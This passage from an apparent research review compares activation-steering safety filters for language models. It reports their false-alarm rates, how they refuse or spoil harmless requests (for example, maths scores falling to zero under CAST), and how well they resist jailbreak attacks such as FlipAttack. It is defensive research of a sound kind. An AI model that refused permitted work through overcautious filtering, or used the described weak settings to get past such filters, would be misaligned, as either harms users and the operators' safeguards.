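A classifier that only blocks answers can average its scores over many tokens before acting, so one unusual hidden state need not trigger a block. SaP and BarrierSteer lack this advantage because they act on each token as it is generated.

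### Rejecting whatever SaP flags

Neither SaP nor BarrierSteer has a published count of how often it fires on harmless text. The closest substitute is the results for a variant of SaP that writes "Sorry" instead of steering, because a harmless question that triggers it should get a spoiled answer. Chen and colleagues ran this variant on MMLU and against an adaptive attack.

| Model | MMLU, no filter | MMLU, steering | MMLU, rejection | Adaptive attack success: no filter / steering / rejection |
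|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 60 / 2 / 0 |
| Ministral-8B | 63.4 | 63.3 | 28.5 | 100 / 14 / 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 100 / 100 / 90 |

Ministral's MMLU accuracy fell by 34.9 points with rejection and by 0.1 points with steering. If false alarms caused the whole drop under rejection, the filter must have flagged at least 34.9% of the questions, since it turned that many correct answers into wrong ones.

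The true share could be much higher, because the filter presumably also flagged questions that Ministral would have got wrong anyway. If it flagged those equally often, and every flagged answer was marked wrong, the share is 1 − 28.5/63.4, or 55%. Chen and colleagues don't say how they scored flagged answers, and some unusable answers may still have earned marks. Self Reminder, a defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt, scored exactly 22.9% on both Ministral and Qwen2. Two different models are unlikely to reach the same low score by reasoning, so the scoring program may have picked one fixed option when it found no usable answer. If flagged answers also scored 22.9%, the share would be about 86%.

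All these estimates assume that the rejection and steering runs used the same polytope and threshold, and that nothing else in the rejection run broke the scoring. In the MMLU table, the unfiltered Qwen2 scores 52.7% but several other defences on the same model all score 55.4%, which suggests that the runs did not share one set-up. Discrepancies of that size are far too small to explain a loss of 35 points.

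The failures are unlikely to have accumulated over a long answer, because an MMLU answer is a single letter and the filter may have run only once or a few times per question. If Ministral's hidden states failed the test at the same rate during longer answers, almost every harmless 300-token answer would be corrected at least once.

Steering may have left accuracy intact because most exam questions produce states that violate only one or two facets. At Ministral's low λ of 0.25, moving such a state may bring too little benefit, so SaP's search would leave it almost where it was. Moving a state that violates many facets brings more benefit, so the search moves it further. Successful attacks may mostly produce states of this second kind, which would also fit the incoherent text that Chen and colleagues observed on Ministral under attack. They did not report how far the states moved, so this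 is a guess. The search may instead have moved the states a long way without changing which option letter was most probable.

The MMLU score under steering is a very weak indicator of how often the filter activates. A filter can flag a third or more of harmless questions without appearing to reduce performance on a test that requires only a one-letter answer.

On Llama 2, rejection stopped every adaptive attack and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 points, so the polytope separated attacks from exam questions well. On Qwen2, the score fell by only 1.5 points, but 90% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded, which means the filter failed to flag most of them. Ministral's polytope flagged all the adaptive attacks, but also a large share of the exam questions. Ministral and Llama 2 had almost the same classification accuracy on held-out examples, about 91%, so accuracy measured on attack data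 did not predict how often the filter would flag ordinary questions.

### Direct measurements of false positives

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) report false positives directly in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, a follow-up to SaP. They used BeaverTails to train several kinds of constraint on hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B. They tested a single classifier for all 14 BeaverTails harm categories on 29,414 held-out examples, about half of them safe.

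A polytope with 36 facets wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe examples and missed 5.2% of the unsafe ones. A second design, which used cylinders instead of flat facets, wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 8.3%. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 94% and 95%, but the polytope produced four times as many false alarms. The cylinders did not work as intended. Of the 36, 27 shrank to a radius of zero, which left a test based mainly on position along each axis. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower accuracy to facets of unequal scale.

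Cones worked better than either. A cone constraint treats a state as unsafe if it lies within a learned angle of an axis, which suits harmful examples that cluster around one direction. With two cones per harm category, the five best training schedules had false-positive rates of 2.6% to 3.3% and accuracies of about 96%.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose one answer in a hundred is harmful. At these rates, among 10,000 answers, the polytope would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 673 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly seven alarms in eight would be false. The share is much lower on the benchmark because half its examples are unsafe.

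Uehara and colleagues also tested a polytope as a blocking filter for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts, some harmful and some helpful. Without any filter, the model already blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts and allowed 96.5% of the helpful ones. With the polytope, it blocked 84.1% of the harmful prompts, a gain of 1.7 points, and allowed 89.3% of the helpful ones, a loss of 7.2 points. NemoGuard, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that reads the text, gained 0.6 points and lost 1.0 on the same measures when it checked outputs. It took about 59 milliseconds per check, against 0.18 for the polytope. Uehara and colleagues suggest that the polytope's extra blocking may be acceptable in high-risk settings, but 1.7 points is a small gain for a filter that rejects about one more helpful prompt in fourteen.

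Uehara and colleagues used their constraints only for detection, not to steer the model, and did not test them against optimised attacks. If the constraints were used for steering, the 7.2-point loss would reduce helpfulness only to the extent that the corrections made the answers worse.

### Several constraints at once

Operators may want separate constraints for violence, fraud, privacy and so on. A harmless state then has to pass all of them. If each of K constraints wrongly flags a share q of harmless tokens, together they wrongly flag between q and Kq. Fourteen constraints that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless tokens would together flag between 0.1% and 1.4%.

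The more the constraints overlap, the lower the total number of false alarms falls in that range, so thirty facets needn't produce thirty times as many as one. Uehara and colleagues found a lot of duplication in polytopes that started from random facets. In categories such as discrimination and violence, the number of facets an unsafe example violated rose in proportion to the number available, while accuracy stayed flat. When they first trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features) and placed the facets according to clusters in its features, two facets per category gave the best accuracy in 12 of the 14 categories. Chen and colleagues also found that many of their facets rarely fired on the training data.

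BarrierSteer's smooth merging adds another source of error because it can put the merged score up to ln(K)/κ below the lowest of the K constraint scores. A state is guaranteed a merged score of zero or more only if its lowest score is at least ln(K)/κ. For 14 constraints and κ = 100, the value used in the HarmBench tests, the difference is at most 0.026, which is negligible unless the scores themselves are tiny.

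Tran and colleagues did combine 14 barriers, but with κ = 0.01. They trained one barrier for each risk category in WildGuardMix, a collection that includes harmful prompts, and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,120 held-out prompts. Without a filter, 22.77% of the responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and all 14 reduced it to 0.86%, or about ten responses.

At κ = 0.01, the merged score can be up to 264 below the lowest of the 14 barrier scores. A state that scored 1 on every barrier would pass them all but have a merged score of about −263. The published algorithm checks each barrier individually, so it would not correct this state. But Tran and colleagues elsewhere describe the merged score as the trigger, in which case the filter would correct almost every token unless the individual scores ran into the hundreds. Under the published algorithm, false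 alarms would be rarer but severe, because a state that narrowly failed one barrier could receive a correction meant for a deficit of more than 200. This experiment used a correction strength of α = 1, the highest in any of their sweeps, so the correction would target the whole deficit at once.

Protection depended heavily on κ. With κ between 0.01 and 0.2, 0.7% to 1.2% of responses were harmful. The share rose to 4.3% at κ = 1 and was between 7.6% and 9.0% from κ = 2 to κ = 50, which is worse than the average barrier on its own. Tran and colleagues explain that the filter uses all the constraints when κ is low but mainly the most violated one when κ is high. Consistent with this, 1.8% of responses were harmful with an exact solver that enforced all 14 constraints without smoothing. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using every barrier, but the huge deficit at low κ could account for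 some of the rest.

The single barriers also blocked harms they were not trained on. The copyright barrier, for instance, cut the harmful rate over all 14 categories to 5.7%. It may have learned something general about harmful answers, or about complying as opposed to refusing. The strong correction may also have disrupted the model enough to stop it answering properly. Harmful rates alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

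Tran and colleagues report no MMLU, GSM8K or XSTest results for the 14 barriers. The closest evidence comes from their HarmBench barriers. On the same Qwen2 model, the default version refused harmless prompts most often at α = 1. On Gemma-2-9B, MMLU accuracy was still 68.8% at κ = 10, and most of the loss from lowering κ came between κ = 10 and κ = 1. GSM8K accuracy also fell, from between 67% and 70% at the higher values to 54.7% at κ = 1. The 14-barrier experiment used κ = 0.01 and an α five times as high as in the Gemma test, so many of its harmless responses may have been refusals or nonsense.

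## Limiting the intervention to harmful inputs

No learned boundary separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, so some researchers make the correction depend on the input. Most start from fixed-direction steering, which needs this most. When *AlphaSteer* added one refusal vector to every prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta chat model, every test attack failed, but the model fully answered only 4% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% without steering. The methods below are meant to keep most of that protection while letting the model answer harmless requests.

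### CAST: a gate on the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put an on-off switch in front of a refusal vector v. Their method, CAST, compares the hidden state h with a second learned direction, the condition vector c:

$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

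Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of length. The expression simplifies to |h·c| / (|h||c|), which is 1 when h lies along c and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The code also applies tanh to the projection, which changes the values somewhat. The inequality can also be reversed, so that the gate opens when similarity is low.

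To find c, Lee and colleagues had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt and took the main axis along which the two groups varied. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the inequality.

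*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which tested CAST with the published code, notes that CAST's gate checks its condition only while the model reads the prompt. A long answer is therefore no more likely to trigger a false alarm than a short one, unlike with SaP or BarrierSteer, but any false alarm affects the whole answer.

*C-ΔΘ* and *PatchBench* (2026), an independent test of such methods, both choose the gate with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This can favor a gate that refuses more harmless requests. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a gate that catches 95 harmful ones and raises 5 false alarms has an F1 of 0.950. One that catches 99 and raises 9 false alarms has an F1 of 0.952, so choosing by F1 would select the second gate even though it refuses almost twice as many harmless requests.

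Lee and colleagues report that CAST makes models refuse harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model refuses to name two countries that use the euro when the refusal vector is always on, and answers when the gate controls it. (Its first "country" is the European Union, but a model that small could make the mistake without any steering.)

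*AlphaSteer* found a much worse failure when it tested CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2-9B, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Without steering, the models solved 79% to 96% of GSM8K questions and 44% to 67% of MATH questions. With CAST, all three scored zero on both. On Llama, the gate opened when similarity fell below the threshold, as it did for most of the mathematics prompts.

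A gate that opens on low similarity risks opening on harmless text that is unfamiliar. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a prompt unlike anything in the fitting data tends to get a low score. The search used Alpaca's everyday instructions, which probably did little to ensure that the gate would stay closed for competition mathematics.

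The same models still complied with most XSTest prompts, and their compliance fell by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Someone who checked only for refusals of dangerous-sounding questions would therefore have missed the failure. Some damaged responses were also stranger than refusals. When asked what to cook for a sick girlfriend, Gemma with CAST said it could give medical advice, claimed that greasy or spicy food is good for sick people, and then said it could not give medical advice.

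How much CAST harms ordinary answers depends heavily on how it is set up. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, ran it on the same three models. On Gemma, their version blocked 34% of attacks and left the quality of ordinary answers unchanged, scoring 50.3 on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of the unsteered model and 50 means equal quality. The version in *AlphaSteer* blocked 73% and scored 24.7. On the other two models, the *AlphaSteer* version also blocked more attacks and gave worse ordinary answers. The two papers used different sets of attacks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but stronger settings in *AlphaSteer* would explain both the extra blocking and the worse answers.

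### AdaSteer: a strength that varies with the prompt

A gate gives a borderline prompt either the full refusal vector or nothing. AdaSteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, calculates a strength for each prompt instead. It uses two directions:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_{RD} + \lambda_c v_{HD}.$$

The rejection direction v_RD is the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answered. Zhao and colleagues found that the further a jailbreak lies from the refused prompts along this direction, the more strongly the model has to be steered before it refuses. They modeled the required strength λ_r as a linear function of the prompt's position along the direction, pos: λ_r = w_r·pos + b_r.

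Some harmless prompts lie as far along that direction as jailbreaks do, so the second term is meant to cancel the push on them. Its strength, λ_c, is also a fitted linear function of the prompt's position, but along a harmfulness direction, which runs from harmful prompts the model answered to harmless prompts it answered.

The formula for v_HD has a consequence that is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues project the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, so v_HD is just a multiple, k, of v_RD. The whole update is therefore

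$$h' = h + (\lambda_r + k\lambda_c)\,v_{RD}.$$

AdaSteer moves every hidden state along a single line by λ_r + kλ_c, so a harmless prompt's hidden state stays where it is only if the two terms cancel. If λ_r is 0.20, for example, a kλ_c of −0.15 moves the state 0.05 towards refusal, and a kλ_c of −0.25 moves it 0.05 towards compliance.

The results reflect both possibilities. The table gives the average over seven attack methods and the share of harmless prompts that the model fully answered, averaged over XSTest and a similar test called OKTest. (The unsteered Llama average is recalculated from the seven published rates, because the printed figure of 38.1% doesn't match them.)

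| Model | Attacks blocked, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 → 91.9 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 48.3 |

Llama and Gemma refused fewer harmless prompts with AdaSteer than without it, while Qwen refused more. The gains are less surprising because Zhao and colleagues fitted λ_c to harmless prompts that each model had wrongly refused. They took these prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse, and XSTest and OKTest contain the same kind of request. The losses are small on AlpacaEval, which covers more ordinary instructions. Neither kind of test would reveal a failure on mathematics like the one seen with CAST.

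### AlphaSteer: a vector that vanishes on harmless states

AlphaSteer changes an activation h to h' = h + λΔh, where Δ is a learned matrix. The matrix is meant to make Δh zero for the harmless training prompts and close to a refusal vector r for the malicious ones.

An example in three dimensions shows how one matrix can do both. Suppose that the hidden states of all the harmless training prompts have a third coordinate of zero, such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). They lie in a flat plane. The directions perpendicular to all of them form the null space, which here is the third axis. A malicious prompt has the state (1, 1, 2), and the refusal vector is r = (−2, 0, 1). The matrix

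$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

ignores the first two coordinates and turns the malicious state into exactly r.

Suppose the gardener's question about slugs has the state (3, 2, 0). It lies in the plane, so Δh is zero and the state doesn't change at any strength λ. Another user asks how to put down a dying goldfish humanely. Nothing in the training set resembled this question, and its state is (3, 2, 1). At λ = 1 the filter adds (−1, 0, 0.5), half the refusal vector, and at λ = 2 it adds the whole vector. The question is as harmless as the gardener's, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because its state lies outside the plane.

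Across thousands of harmless prompts, hidden states extend at least slightly in nearly every direction, so an exact null space may be empty. AlphaSteer therefore ranks the directions by how far the harmless states extend along them and treats the extent as zero for the lowest 60%. On Llama, with 4,096 dimensions, this protects about 1,640 directions and leaves the other 2,460 or so open to steering. As a result, the steering vector for harmless prompts is small instead of zero.

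Higher dimensions provide a further safeguard that the small example can't show. The fit for Δ penalises large matrices, so Δ responds little to directions that are absent from the malicious training prompts. An unfamiliar harmless prompt therefore gets a large push only if it leaves the harmless region in a direction that is also present in malicious prompts.

*AlphaSteer* fitted the null space to about 14,000 harmless prompts: roughly 10,000 from Alpaca, 4,000 from Coconot (a dataset about when models should decline a request) and 900 from the MATH training set. It compared the result with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt. Attack figures are averages over seven attack methods, recalculated from the individual rates because some printed averages don't match them. The two mathematics tests used 100 questions each, so one percentage point is one question.

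| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 49.4 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| | always on | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| | always on | 100.0 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |
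| Gemma-2-9B | none | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| | always on | 99.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.1 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the always-on vector's protection and lost only 1.2 to 2.8 points of compliance on XSTest. Under an adaptive attack that optimised its prompts for 200 steps with the steering running, Llama refused 95.5% of attempts with AlphaSteer and 79.5% with the always-on vector.

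Several of the tests resemble the fitting data. AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, as Alpaca does, and the MATH questions come from the same source as 900 of the training prompts. *AlphaSteer* checked the effect of the MATH overlap by removing all the mathematics from the harmless data. Llama then scored 48 on MATH and 84 on GSM8K, no worse than before. The largest drop on any model was four questions, on GSM8K with Qwen. A prompt can therefore differ from the fitting data and still escape steering, presumably because mathematics has little in common with malicious requests.

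The amount of harmless data matters more. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, Llama still solved 78% of the GSM8K questions but answered only 58% of the XSTest prompts. With 1,000, it solved only 46% of the GSM8K questions. Neither reduction weakened protection against attacks. XSTest prompts share their vocabulary with dangerous ones, so they probably leave the harmless region in exactly the directions that Δ responds to, and it takes many examples to cover those directions.

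The share of directions treated as the null space acts as a second strength setting. On Llama, raising it from 60% to 99% increased the share of attacks blocked from 93% to 99%, but XSTest compliance fell to 78% and GSM8K accuracy to 33%. Lowering it to 30% barely reduced protection against the seven standard attacks.

Attacks can also succeed more often when the vector is small. FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing or reordering its letters or words. Three of its four versions succeeded against Llama at least 85% of the time at λ = 0.4, but no more than 16% of the time at the default of 0.5. An operator who lowered λ slightly to interfere less with harmless requests could therefore lose nearly all protection against some attacks that the fitting data didn't cover.

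AlphaSteer fits the null space only to the state at the last token of each prompt, so the fit doesn't directly protect the states in the middle of a harmless answer. The GSM8K results suggest that this did little harm on those problems, which require written working.

### DSAS: a strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set the strength separately at every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, can be added to any existing way of steering. If T(h) is the steered version of a hidden state, DSAS mixes it with the original:

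$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h + b)}}.$$

For a fixed vector v with strength λ, the steered state is h' = h + gλv, where the gate g is a logistic classifier's estimated probability that the state h comes from unwanted text. The state gets nearly the full push when g is 0.95 and a twentieth of it when g is 0.05. Because g never reaches 0, as it could with a threshold, every harmless token moves slightly at every steered layer. If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of text apart, g stays near 0.5 and all text gets about half the push.

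Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built DSAS to reduce toxic language, not to refuse requests. They fitted the gate to 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to provoke toxic completions. They first averaged the hidden states over each sentence, because the data has no labels for which words make a sentence toxic. Unlike BarrierSteer's token-by-token labels, averaging avoids marking ordinary words as toxic, but the gate is then applied to single tokens after being fitted only to averages.

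The table shows the percentage of toxic completions on a separate set of test prompts. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3% of its original value.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Fixed vector with DSAS | CAST | AlphaSteer |
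|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 16.3 |

Every method was held to the same limit on damage, so the gate's benefit appears as lower toxicity. The gate let the operator intervene more strongly on toxic text with about the same damage elsewhere. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU accuracy was 60.8% for the original model, 60.0% with the ungated vector and 59.8% with DSAS.

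Wikipedia and MMLU are quite unlike the 32 harmless sentences, so they are a fairer test of unfamiliar text than XSTest was for AdaSteer. They provide less evidence about harmless text close to the boundary, such as a history of racial slurs or a novel with an abusive character. The main experiments don't test for false refusals.

AlphaSteer does worse here than in its own evaluation, and worse than an ungated vector on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer overfits when data are scarce because its matrix, Δ, has so many parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Δ has nearly 17 million entries, while the DSAS gate has 4,097. AlphaSteer's own losses with 3,000 harmless prompts support that explanation. Which method does better may therefore depend on whether an operator has dozens of harmless examples or many thousands.

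Even when a gate correctly picks which text to change, the vector can still ruin that text. In a demonstration that used bananas in place of toxic content, the model was given a story about an old man and his two sons. An ungated vector made it switch to writing about computer code, while with DSAS, at twice the strength, it continued the story. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gate opened as intended and the model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

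### BarrierSteer's trigger with a fixed correction

In an experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues kept BarrierSteer's learned barrier as a detector but replaced its calculated correction with a fixed one. Whenever the barrier classified a state as unsafe, one version added a fixed direction pointing from unsafe to safe states, and the other removed the state's component along that direction.

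| Correction after the same trigger | Static attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 19.5% |
| Add a fixed vector | 18.2% |
| Remove a fixed direction | 12.5% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% |

BarrierSteer acts only when the detector fires, and it stopped every attack, so the detector was evidently good enough. The fixed vector must have failed because it pushed too weakly or in the wrong direction. Tran and colleagues conclude that BarrierSteer's advantage comes from adapting the correction to each state as well as from intervening at the right time.

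That conclusion holds for the vectors Tran and colleagues used, but it doesn't extend to fixed directions in general. *AlphaSteer* used a refusal vector taken from the difference between refused and answered prompts. When always on, it stopped 99.4% of a different set of attacks on the same model, but it was strong enough to stop the model answering almost anything. A well-chosen fixed vector applied only when BarrierSteer's trigger fires might therefore have done much better, but Tran and colleagues didn't test whether a different strength would improve their results.

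They also report only attack success for the two conditional versions. Removing the fixed direction at every token had roughly halved Gemma's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. If the trigger rarely fires on harmless text, making the removal conditional should recover most of that loss, and the size of the recovery would have indirectly measured how often BarrierSteer raises false alarms.

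## Fluency and coherence

Each layer is trained on the vectors that earlier layers produce from real text. If a corrected hidden state is unlike any of those vectors, later layers may process it unpredictably, and the model may pick an odd token.

Once the model picks an odd word, it has to continue from it. Suppose a correction during the slug-trap answer turns "You will need 30 grams" into "You will need 30 slug". The model would almost never write this on its own, and continuing from it makes further broken phrases more likely. A brief correction can therefore spoil the rest of an answer even if the filter never acts again.

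### Length and direction

A hidden state has a length and a direction, and adding a vector usually changes both. If μ is a direction of length 1 and λ is the strength, the new length, as You, Deng and Chen (2026) show in *Spherical Steering*, is

$$|h + \lambda\mu| = \sqrt{|h|^2 + 2\lambda\,\mu\cdot h + \lambda^2}.$$

With λ = 50, a state of length 100 that is perpendicular to μ grows to length 112 and turns by 27 degrees. A state that points along μ grows to 150, and one that points the opposite way shrinks to 50, both without turning.

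Changing the length of a hidden state may take it well outside its normal range, because lengths at any one layer vary little from input to input, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) notes. Lengths grow from layer to layer, however, so a steering strength that is mild in late layers can be overwhelming in early ones. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, cite this growth as one reason fixed strengths are hard to tune.

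The effect of a hidden state's length on the text is less obvious. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale the state to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step, so those steps respond only to its direction. But length still matters, because each step adds its result to the original vector, not the rescaled one. Vu and Nguyen overlook this when they conclude that only direction matters. If a step adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, it turns a state of length 50 by about 11 degrees, one of length 100 by 6 degrees and one of length 150 by 4 degrees. Lengthening a state therefore weakens the influence of every later layer, and shortening it strengthens that influence.

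This could explain the findings of *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026). The seven language models it studied encoded concepts mainly in the hidden state's direction, but the state's length still affected how stable steering was and how it changed the output.

Rotation methods change an activation's direction but keep its length fixed. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering picks a plane that contains the refusal direction, rotates the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle, and leaves the rest unchanged. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already align with the target feature. Vu and Nguyen report that their method preserved general language ability in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they tested this on benchmarks shortened to 100 examples each, which could miss small losses.

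Spherical Steering rotates the whole state towards a target direction along the shortest path. A gate sets the angle, which is zero when the state already looks truthful and larger when it looks less truthful. You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two judge models rated whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Of the comparison methods below, CAA adds fixed vectors to whole layers, and ITI adds them to selected attention components.

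| Model | Steering | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| | ITI | 89.7 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| | CAA | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| | Spherical Steering | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| | ITI | 99.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| | CAA | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| | Spherical Steering | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

You et al. treat the product of truthfulness and informativeness as a measure of generation quality and say that the additive methods consistently lower it, although CAA raised it slightly on Llama. The product is a poor measure of fluency, because an evasive reply such as "I have no comment" is fluent but uninformative. On Qwen, the additive methods made nearly every answer truthful and many more of them uninformative, as one would expect if the model gave more evasive replies. The results suggest that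 rotation made the model less evasive, but they don't show that addition garbled its text.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of rotation from the effect of gating, because Spherical Steering has a gate and the additive methods act on every input. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own tests of the method. *GGSS* (2026) separated the two effects by giving addition and rotation the same gate, in experiments on reducing bias in models that process both images and text. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the difference between them was within sampling noise. On Pixtral-12B, addition cut accuracy on a benchmark of image questions by 6.3 points, while rotation preserved it.

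*GGSS* also tested adding a vector and then shrinking the result back to the original length. At the highest strength on Pixtral, this left 72 of 80 responses unparseable, so keeping the length fixed doesn't guarantee readable text. A large enough vector can still turn the state most of the way towards the vector's direction, leaving little of what the state originally represented.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compared rotating a model's activations with applying a matched additive update to make it refuse harmful prompts. The rotation blocked more attacks, and both methods left the hidden states of harmless prompts near their original positions in a two-dimensional plot. The plot omits nearly all of the hidden states' thousands of dimensions, so it is weak evidence about the fluency of the generated text.

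SaP and BarrierSteer both look for a small correction, though they let the length of the state change. A correction of length d changes that length by at most d. If the state's length L is greater than d, the correction turns the state by at most arcsin(d/L). The correction of 4.6 in the earlier BarrierSteer example would turn a state of length 100 by no more than 3 degrees, but could turn a state of length 10 by 27 degrees.

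### SaP under attack and on ordinary questions

SaP made Ministral-8B's output incoherent under many attacks but hardly changed the model's MMLU accuracy. Chen and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, in which a model answers open-ended questions over two turns of conversation and a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn, without → with SaP | Second turn, without → with SaP | Average, without → with SaP |
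|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.54 → 6.98 | 5.46 → 6.21 | 6.00 → 6.59 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.55 → 9.01 | 6.98 → 7.64 | 7.26 → 8.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 6.90 → 6.29 | 5.15 → 4.70 | 6.03 → 5.49 |

Ministral, the model with the incoherent output under attack, gained the most on ordinary conversation, at 1.07 points. Nothing in SaP's design should improve answers to ordinary questions that much, and Chen and colleagues mention fluctuations in the judges' scores. If chance can produce that gain, it could also account for Qwen's loss of 0.54 or hide a real loss on Llama. The scores do rule out widespread gibberish, and Chen and colleagues report that all the models wrote coherent sentences on this test, with no sign of refusals.

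Both findings can be true because MMLU and MT-Bench consist of ordinary questions, while the incoherence appears where the filter has to change the most responses. Without a filter, the eight static attack methods succeeded on average 50% of the time on Ministral, 19% on Qwen and 7% on Llama. With SaP, the average was below 2% on all three. SaP therefore had to change about half of Ministral's responses to these attacks, but only about one in fourteen of Llama's.

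SaP may be active on ordinary questions, since the rejection variant appeared to flag at least a third of the MMLU questions on Ministral. MT-Bench requires the model to write whole paragraphs, so its scores suggest that corrections on ordinary prompts are either rare or too small to harm the writing.

The way SaP measures distance could make its larger corrections more disruptive. It adds up the absolute changes, so the smallest correction tends to change a few numbers a lot rather than many numbers a little. If a facet requires 2x + 1.9y to fall by 4, the smallest correction by SaP's measure lowers x by 2 and leaves y alone, while the smallest by straight-line distance lowers both by about 1. Across 4,096 numbers with nearly equal weights, SaP's correction could be about 64 times as long in straight-line distance as the shortest one, and could put a single number far outside its usual range.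 SaP's search may stop before it reaches that correction, so this is only a possible cause.

Chen and colleagues don't report perplexity or the number of incoherent responses. They also don't say how coherent the unfiltered models were under the same attacks, some of which may disrupt the output even without a filter.

Incoherent output hardly matters to the operator when it goes to an attacker, but it does matter when a harmless request has hidden states as far outside the safe set as an attack's. A toxicologist's question about lethal doses might be such a request. MT-Bench's general questions are unlikely to include many of these.

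### Measuring coherence while the correction acts

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured text quality on prompts that call for a correction. They gave Llama 3.3 70B standing instructions to conceal a mistake from a user or to treat a distressed user coldly, then steered the model back towards honesty or compassion.

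To find the direction for each trait, they averaged the hidden states within each good or bad answer and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. Let ρ be a token's position along that direction and m the classifier's boundary. They compared three corrections, each applied at a single layer.

The fixed-coefficient method, SwFC, moves every token by α times the gap between the average good and bad positions. Like SaP, the other two methods test each token and move only those that fail, which here means tokens whose position ρ is below the boundary m. The target method, StTP, moves the token to a set position, α standard deviations beyond the average good answer. The mirror method, StMP, moves it by 2α(m − ρ), which reflects it across the boundary when α = 1.

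Suppose the boundary is at 0, the average good and bad answers are at 4 and −4, and the standard deviation is 0.5. These positions are invented, but the strengths are the ones Herbster and colleagues used for honesty: 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP.

| Token's position | Moved by SwFC | Moved by StTP | Moved by StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
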